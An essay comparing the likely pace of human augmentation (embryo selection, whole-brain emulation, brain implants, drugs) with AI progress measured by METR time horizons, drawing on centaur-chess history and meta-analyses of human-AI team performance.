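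Genetic enhancement that starts with an embryo takes decades to produce an adult. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048 and would probably be in their late twenties before finishing a doctorate. Testing adds to the delay, since researchers would want to know how the first edited children turned out before recommending the procedure. Better laboratory methods can't shorten childhood, so these people may reach adulthood too late if AI continues to improve quickly.

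### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain in software. An emulated scientist could in principle run faster than a living one, or in many copies at once. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory or report that there wasn't one.

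The work has three stages:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The process destroys the brain, so an emulation would not augment the original person, and whether the copy would still be that person is a separate question.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct its mistakes.
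3. **Simulate.** Programmers give each neuron and synapse equations that describe how it responds to signals, and adjust them to match recordings from living brains.

The largest brain that scientists have fully mapped neuron by neuron is the adult fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. The largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the data were first released.

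Checking each neuron took experts more than three and a half hours. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Software is rapidly reducing this work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse brain would take up to 17 years to map and that the checking alone would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Max Schons, who co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, now thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

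Simulations have grown faster than maps, because programmers can fill gaps in the data with estimates. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any individual mouse. Other teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simpler neurons. These projects show that computers can handle this many neurons and synapses, but the results aren't emulations.

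The fly is still the most advanced case of brain emulation. The start-up Eon Systems says that it has connected a model of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body that produces several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company has not released the link between brain and body, which is the new part. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very optimistic, because nobody has mapped a mouse brain and Schons expects the map alone to take about five years.

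A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, for almost four decades. Models based on it can reproduce basic movements, but nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. The map shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly they affect one another or how chemicals such as hormones change their activity. No recording method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

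Learning may be the hardest part of a brain to reproduce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose author worked with an AI model on the text and calculations, points out that most demonstrations keep the strength of each synapse fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories, so an emulated researcher couldn't build on the previous day's work. Learning how synapses change over days would require observing the same ones repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue.

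Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Money is one obstacle, as MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping could cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, still nearly $100 billion for one human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation at the speed of a living brain would then take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips.

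Even an estimate of "a few decades" depends on scientists finding out which biological details an emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues say is unresolved. It might need only neurons and synapses, or also hormones, supporting cells and individual proteins. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. The model could be valuable for medicine, but if it learns to predict measurements, it would be closer to a simulation than an emulation.

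### Smarter people as problem-solvers

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that trying to keep up with AI through enhancement is like building a cyborg horse in 1908 and expecting it to compete with a Model T Ford. They still support enhancement because they think smarter people could help humanity find a way out of the danger. Enhanced people might solve problems that have defeated everyone else, such as how to make a very capable AI reliably do what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI research and development to stop in the meantime.

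Small average gains could matter because they have the largest proportional effect at the top of the range. About 135 in every 100,000 people score above 145 on an IQ scale. If embryo selection raised the average by 7 points and left the spread unchanged, about 570 would. But 420,000 ordinary births would produce as many such people as 100,000 births using IVF and selection. Finding and educating talented children who already exist might therefore produce more good researchers sooner. The case for repeated selection or emulation is stronger, because either might produce abilities that no living person has.

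More intelligence doesn't guarantee better judgement. *We have to Upgrade* argues that people must become far more intelligent to have a good future with AI, but warns against making them much more powerful without making them wiser. Embryo selection is poorly suited to increasing wisdom, because researchers would need a good test of wisdom and results from hundreds of thousands of people to build a score for it. Clever people can also be dishonest or reckless, and enhancement would make such people more dangerous.

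This problem is more acute with emulation. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that enhanced or emulated human minds would already have human values, which would avoid the difficulty of giving those values to an AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* partly agrees, but warns that an emulated person would be very powerful, isolated from the rest of humanity, and able to modify their own mind. Someone trustworthy in ordinary life might not remain so under those conditions.

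niplav's warning about BCIs, that they would also help the people who build AI, applies here too. Enhanced people with a gift for solving technical problems would be valuable to AI companies, and nobody could oblige a child selected for intelligence to work on safety. Brain research could have the same effect before it enhanced anyone. If neuroscientists discovered how part of the cortex computes, AI developers could copy the method long before anyone emulated a person. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar worry about working out how the brain stores knowledge.

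The seriousness of this second danger depends on how much AI researchers still have to learn from the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. That figure is an average, so it allows for a small chance of a discovery that matters much more. If the estimate is right, the speedup from a modest research budget is a weak reason to oppose emulation, and the gifted recruits seem the greater concern.

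The proposal also depends heavily on the halt. If enhancement begins with embryos, governments would have to stop AI development for at least twenty years before the first selected children could help, and probably closer to thirty before many of them were experienced researchers. A halt that long would prevent most of the danger while it lasted, whether or not anyone was enhanced. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, who left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, thinks extra effort would lengthen the delay more than it would speed up enhancement research.

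Defenders could reply that a halt needs a safe way to end, and that smarter researchers might find one. That is a reasonable argument for funding enhancement alongside a halt. But ordinary researchers would also have those decades to work on the problem, so enhancement would be decisive only if the problem were too hard for them but solvable by somewhat more able people. In the meantime, a halt would also do more than embryo selection to protect people's jobs and political influence, because employers and governments would still need people for whatever existing AI could not do.

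## How fast augmentation moves compared with AI

Augmentation that takes twenty years to arrive is too late only if AI takes over people's work sooner. The best-known measure of AI progress has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period, and no measure of human augmentation has grown nearly as fast. Comparing these growth rates can mislead because they measure different things. It is safer to compare when augmentation might arrive with when AI might take over people's work.

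### How METR measures AI progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it sets the length as the average time of those who succeed. AI models then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

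Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with an eight-hour time horizon still can't do everything a person does in a working day. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and results a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, vague goals and knowledge built up over years. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

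In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls forecasting that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do most of the test tasks, few of which were long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

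METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November, after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend, since five hours in late 2025, doubling every four months, would become 40 hours a year later.

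| Period | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days (7 months) | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days (6 months) | Greenblatt |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days (4.4 months) | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | METR |
| As of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | Faisal |

The older figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). METR (2026) used more tasks and newer models for the January figure, and in March corrected an error that had affected its measurements. The calculations below use four and seven months, which cover most of the range.

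The doubling times seem more reliable than the time horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much both depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error in those estimates could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

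### Benchmarks and real work

AI does much worse on real work than METR's tasks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap may come from differences in the human times, because an expert in a particular field can sometimes do a task ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR hires.

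Models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

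A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months per doubling or 35 months at seven. How quickly the gap closes depends on AI's progress at real work, which Naam thinks is much slower than these rates. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far less between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

OpenAI's results at lower success rates look more impressive. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March. By October they completed 46% of these and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They did better in October on tasks twice as long, so by this measure their time horizon more than doubled in seven months. Both findings could be right if models are improving faster at completing hard tasks some of the time than at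 completing easy ones reliably, but an employer who wants to do without people needs reliability.

### How fast implants have improved

The silicon arrays in the 2017 cursor study had 96 electrodes each, and the implant that Paradromics' first long-term participant received in 2026 has more than 400. At that rate, the number of electrodes doubles about every four and a half years. The best cursor score rose from 3.7 to just over 10 bits per second in roughly the same period, doubling about every six years. The fastest speech implant in the earlier table still dates from 2023.

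These rates come from a few devices, and other devices would give different rates. They can't be compared directly with METR's, because extra electrodes and a faster cursor don't help anyone finish a week-long programming project. Once cursor scores pass what a mouse can do, further gains may matter little to healthy people.

A fair comparison would test augmented people and AI on the same tasks. METR already has data on how long professionals take on the tasks it uses to test AI, so researchers could give those tasks to people with and without a drug or device and compare their times. Until someone does this for a promising form of augmentation, the best way to compare the two is by how many months or years each takes to advance.

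A participant in Neuralink's pivotal trial commits to about two years. In that time, the length of task AI can complete would double six times if it doubles every four months, or between three and four times if it doubles every seven. Neuralink's path from first human implant to a possible American approval would take about seven years, enough for 12 to 21 doublings. Today's embryos will take twenty years to grow up, enough for 34 to 60. Starting from a task that takes one person a working week, even 34 doublings would produce a task that takes more than 300 million years. No job contains such a task, so the trend can't be used to predict what AI will be like by then, but it does suggest that today's embryos will start work in a very different economy.

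### How long a one-time gain lasts

By niplav's reasoning, a one-time gain lasts until AI has improved by the same factor. The time it buys is:

time bought = D × log₂(k)

Here D is AI's doubling time and k is the factor by which augmentation multiplies a person's effectiveness. The table applies the formula to four gains. The smallest comes from the earlier example of a worker who spends 17% of their time typing requests to an AI and gets an implant that makes typing instantaneous.

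| Gain in effectiveness | Doublings of AI needed to cancel it | Time bought at 4 months a doubling | Time bought at 7 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

This delay starts on the date when AI would otherwise have caught up. If AI would have matched an accountant in June 2029, doubling the accountant's effectiveness would postpone that to October 2029 at the faster rate, or January 2030 at the slower one.

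At the current pace, further improvements in augmentation would help only slightly. If a person's effectiveness kept doubling every six years, as the cursor scores have, a twofold lead over AI would last 4.2 months instead of four. To keep up indefinitely, augmentation would have to improve as fast as AI, which means eightfold every year if AI doubles every four months.

Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote the forecast about embryo selection, reached a similar conclusion in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He expected the available enhancements to let people keep up with artificial general intelligence for no more than "a few weeks or months". AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so a combined human-AI system would soon be effectively an AI system. At one doubling every four months, AI would improve by 13% during a delay of three weeks and reach 2.8 times its starting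 level during a delay of six months. Shulman thought enhancement could still be valuable if it helped people make better early decisions, such as how to build the first very capable AI safely.

### Whether people and AI share a scale

The calculation assumes that an AI with twice the time horizon has twice the ability, in the same sense that augmentation might double a person's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. It reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that task length is an uneven guide to difficulty. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

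Speed is also different from ability. Someone who works twice as fast can finish a two-hour task in one hour, but may still be unable to solve a problem they couldn't solve before. A cleverer person might solve it without working any faster. The gains from drugs can't be converted into a value of k at all, because an effect of 0.2 standard deviations describes someone's position among other people.

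Employers care about how useful an AI is, and usefulness may grow more slowly than time horizon. Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes an AI only 20% more useful. A person whose effectiveness doubled would then stay ahead for 3.8 doublings instead of one, or between 15 and 27 months. A twofold gain would last twenty years only if each doubling made the AI no more than about 1% to 2% more useful, which would be surprising, since each doubling lets the AI take on longer projects. The table's figures could easily be off several-fold, but a one-time gain would still probably last months or years rather than a whole career.

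### The cyborg horse

On *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmenting humans to building a cyborg horse. They accept that engineers could in principle build one that keeps pace with the fastest racing car, but say engineers would build the car first, even if work on the horse had started up to twenty years earlier. Car designers can ignore the limits of a horse's body. Similarly, AI developers can add chips or retrain a model without waiting for a wound to heal.

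Another problem with faster connections is that an AI can use them too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who can control ten computers at once by thought. An AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

The horse analogy is about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, so it doesn't rule out a useful role for augmented people alongside weaker systems. It also leaves out politics, since people can tax, restrict or delay AI, unlike horses, which had no say in whether cars replaced them. The analogy is most useful as a warning about which technology arrives first, because an implant could eventually work very well and still come too late to protect anyone's job.

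### If AI speeds up neuroscience

Some advocates hope that AI will speed up augmentation. *We have to Upgrade* lists help from AI among the ways to shorten the wait. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. After examining Anthropic's work for 11 weeks, METR staff concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

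This estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, neuroscientists might get similar help from AI, but augmentation would also have to keep up with faster AI progress. If AI's doubling time fell from four months to two, AI would offset a tenfold gain from augmentation in less than seven months.

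AI can speed up AI research more than brain research, because most AI research happens on computers. Suppose a new implant takes ten years to develop, with four spent on design and analysis and six on animal tests, surgery, follow-up and regulatory review. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 years. Nobody can learn how an electrode performs after two years in the brain without waiting two years. AI could save more time by catching faults before a trial begins, since a company that redesigns its hardware may have to repeat part of the testing.

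One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought that testing alone would take about 15 years, even if researchers already had a method that made chimpanzees much more intelligent. The commenter could imagine radical breakthroughs cutting the whole process to 30 years, but mostly in futures where people had already built superintelligence and survived. Shulman likewise expected advanced AI to develop whole-brain emulation quickly. In both cases AI overtakes people before helping them catch up, so people would get augmentation only if the AI, or whoever controlled it, chose to provide it.

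### If AI slows down

AI progress could slow for technical reasons. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they devote to it. That share can't keep growing for long, so the essay predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet. Its staff also saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in that conclusion.

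Governments and companies could also slow AI deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. If a slowdown stretched AI's doubling time from four months to a year, AI would take 40 months instead of 13 to match a tenfold gain from augmentation. But the slowdown would not make today's drugs stronger or give healthy workers a useful implant to buy.

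A slowdown in AI would help augmentation most if it restricted AI systems that build more capable AI but let neuroscientists keep using AI in the laboratory. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to block AI progress in biomedicine. Such a policy would also delay augmentation.

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so many people could lose their jobs to AI long before it meets that standard.

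Forecasts for augmentation are no more certain. *We have to Upgrade* (2023) guessed that people would need about 15 years to upgrade themselves and would lose control of AI in about six. The commenter who left a neuroscience doctorate had come to think substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. These are personal guesses, but even the more optimistic one has people losing control of AI before they can upgrade themselves.

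### Which could arrive first

A rough date for fast AI is when models might succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on nearly half of research tasks that take two to four hours. Starting from three hours, the task length would have to double 9.4 times, which would take until late 2029 if each doubling took four months, or spring 2032 if each took seven. METR's tasks give earlier dates, between late 2028 and early 2030. These dates are best read as an early case, because a working year is an arbitrary threshold and a model that fails half the time can't simply replace an employee. The slow case is the median expert's date of 2050.

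| Route | When it could be available | Fast AI, about 2028–2032 | Slow AI, about 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Now | Drugs first, with small gains | Drugs first, with small gains |
| Implants for patients | About 2030–2031, if Neuralink's trial succeeds | About the same time | Implants first |
| Implants for healthy workers | After approval for patients, with no date announced | AI probably first | Implants possibly first, if they prove useful |
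| Embryo selection | Embryos selected in 2027 turn 20 in about 2048 | AI first | Almost level, but AI before most of them have much work experience |
| Gene editing for intelligence | At least 20 years after the first births | AI first | AI first, unless the births begin by about 2030 |

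## When a person still improves an AI's work

AI can overtake people in a field without making them useless. For years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a person and a computer together could play better than the computer alone. While people can still improve the AI's work in this way, employers have a reason to keep them on, and an augmented person might be a better partner for the AI. But in experiments, human-AI teams on average do better than people alone and worse than the stronger of the person and the AI working alone. If the AI is stronger, an employer who cares only about the quality of the work may do better without the person.

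### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the research group ACS, divides the automation of a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although it may help them a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so human-AI teams outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI does about as well alone as in a team, and the person's contribution is negligible or harmful.

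Fields reach these periods at different times. The post put chess in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period. Some fields might never reach the AI period, while others might pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it.

A comment under the post proposes a way to tell the periods apart. Suppose someone has $1,000 to divide between human work and AI on a project. In the human period, they get the best result by spending it all on people. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people would make the result worse, because that dollar would no longer buy computing power and the person might introduce mistakes. The best split depends partly on wages and the price of AI, but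 no wage is low enough to justify hiring someone who makes the work worse.

A person working with an AI can always accept its answer, but according to the same comment, this keeps the team from doing worse than the AI alone only in an idealised case. If the AI's judgement is better than the person's 99.9% of the time, the person has to recognise the other 0.1%, and may not be able to.

### How long people helped chess engines

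Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each player used a PC running chess software, a format Kasparov called "Advanced Chess". He recalled in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the computers caught tactical blunders and left the players free to think about strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match was short, but it suggests that a person who gains from working with a computer may still lose ground to rivals who have one too.

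Later "freestyle" tournaments on the website Playchess allowed any kind of help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event with three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They beat grandmasters who had computers of their own and ratings up to about 1,000 points higher. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to analyze positions very deeply. They were not strong players themselves, but they improved the machines' play because they knew which positions needed deeper analysis.

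Engines soon needed less human help. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that an engine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament, in June 2007. Five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone, and no grandmaster qualified. The leading engine ran on 32 processors, while other powerful entries had four or eight, so better hardware partly explains its success. Each side had roughly an hour per game, and at that speed extra processors seem to have helped more than a grandmaster's advice.

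Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to judge 850 performances by human-AI teams in the freestyle events of 2005–2008 and 849 by engines playing alone. The teams chose Stockfish's top move more often than the engines did, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. Their average error was slightly larger, perhaps because they made bigger mistakes when they missed the best move. Some of the engines also had more time than the teams, so the comparison can't isolate what the people contributed.

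The economist Tyler Cowen thought people were adding less and less to the play of chess engines. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the best teams of people and engines had beaten engines alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but might no longer do so by 2013 or 2014. In games of a minute or less, people had been no help for some time. Yet *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that a team led by Anson Williams won a tournament of 30 experienced freestyle players, who could let an engine play unattended. The team won by a single point, which is little evidence that Williams' judgement made the difference. There were few later contests to settle the matter. Ozymandias (2019), in a history on a forum for this kind of chess, mentions only one more sponsored event, in 2017.

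People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that he could still win by doing more research than his opponents. Before a 2017 game against the Russian champion, he found a new twelfth move that seemed at first to lose a piece. A shallow engine search would have rejected the move, but a deeper search confirmed that it was strong.

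Engines based on neural networks have removed most of these chances. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn, a plan too long for the engines to calculate, but the game still ended in a draw. He says strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

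The draws make it hard to tell whether people still contribute. They may add nothing, or they may improve the analysis without turning draws into wins. In the online discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one side argues that people still help by choosing which openings deserve deeper analysis. The other side would remove the person and buy more computing power. One participant suggests a match between Edwards' full set-up and an unmodified engine operated by a novice, but nobody in the discussion could point to such a test. It would need to give both players equal hardware.

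Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that software has also taken over one of the jobs people did in freestyle chess teams, choosing between engines that disagreed.

In chess at tournament speed, people probably remained useful for at least a decade after Deep Blue's victory, and in correspondence chess for about two decades. That is far longer than the months that a one-time gain from augmentation would add at the recent pace of AI progress. But chess is only one game, and even in chess, how long people remained useful depended heavily on the time available for each move.

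### Why other work may differ

Chess has fixed rules, and everyone agrees on who has won. Both players can see the whole board, whereas in poker, as Kasparov points out, some cards are hidden. An engine can also learn by playing itself millions of times, and nobody is hurt when it loses.

Most jobs have few of these features. A manager who hires someone may not know for a year whether it was the right choice, and will never know how the other candidates would have done. They may also have to decide what the job is for, weigh the interests of existing staff and explain the decision to the people it affects. A contributor to the discussion of correspondence chess argues that AI will do worst at such decisions because it has few examples to learn from. Making these decisions a hundred times faster would also be of little use.

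Other work depends much more on speed. The same discussion gives the example of automated share trading, in which a program can react in under 10 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds, even to approve a trade without thinking. The cyborg period will probably end earlier in this kind of work than in decisions like hiring.

These differences may only delay AI. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that computers were already improving at poker despite the hidden cards. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under pressure within a decade, as correspondence chess players have. His forecast relies on an analogy with chess, which suits computers unusually well, so a decade may be too soon for work with unclear goals.

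### Experiments with people, AI and teams

To find out whether a field is in its cyborg period, researchers have to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

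When people were better than the AI at a task, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. This is bad news for people who hope to stay relevant by teaming with AI, because they helped most where the AI was weak.

Results also depended on the type of task. Teams fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They did better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete recommendation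 and the person then chose whether to follow it.

Much of the AI in these experiments is now obsolete. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, on their own, showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better performer. Newer evidence is against reading this as a sign that teams were improving as AI did.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, studied only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The margins of error for the two analyses overlap, so the larger shortfall doesn't show that teams have become worse. But there is no sign that more capable AI has made teams better than AI alone.

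Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Most experiments can therefore show whether a worker should use AI, but not whether the worker improves on what the AI does alone, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to automate a job.

The shortfall of 0.35 is also imperfect evidence about today's systems. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably missing. They checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Comparing a team with the better solo performer in the same experiment also slightly favours the solo performer, because which one does better partly depends on luck. None of these problems obviously hides a large advantage for teams, but results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

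How people and AI share the work may explain some of the variation. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, including when teams were compared with the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Researchers would have to randomly assign teams to different ways of working to learn whether the division itself causes the improvement.

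*Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) that tested whether people help when an AI handles cases unlike those it learned from. On three difficult tasks, the teams of people and AI did not outperform the AI alone. That AI is old too, but a person would probably find a newer one harder to correct.

### When a reviewer helps and when they do harm

A common arrangement is for an AI to answer and a person to check. Whether the check helps depends on how often the person spoils a correct answer and how often they repair a wrong one:

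team accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × f

Here, a is the AI's accuracy, w is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and f is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes.

Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A reviewer wrongly overrides 45 of the correct answers (5%) and fixes 30 of the 100 errors. The team ends up with 885 correct answers, 15 fewer than the AI alone. The reviewer would have to fix 45% of the errors to break even.

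As the AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows how good the reviewer has to be to still improve the AI's work.

| AI accuracy | Share of errors the reviewer must fix to break even, if they override 5% of correct answers | Share of correct answers the reviewer can override and still break even, if they fix 30% of errors |
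|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | impossible | 0.3% |

When the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 5% of its correct answers lowers accuracy to about 95%, even if they fix every error. A reviewer who fixes 30% of the errors improves on the AI only if they override fewer than about one in 300 correct answers.

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper shows how much the reviewer's judgement matters. People classified birds in photographs and looked for fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have overruled at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues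 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

Working faster wouldn't give a reviewer this ability. In the example with 1,000 answers, someone who worked twice as fast would still produce 885 correct answers, in half the time. They could spend the saved time checking more carefully, but extra effort doesn't always help. In the knapsack experiment, healthy people who took stimulants spent longer on each puzzle without solving more. If a drug or device raised the share of errors that the reviewer fixed from 30% to 36%, the team would still get only 891 answers right.

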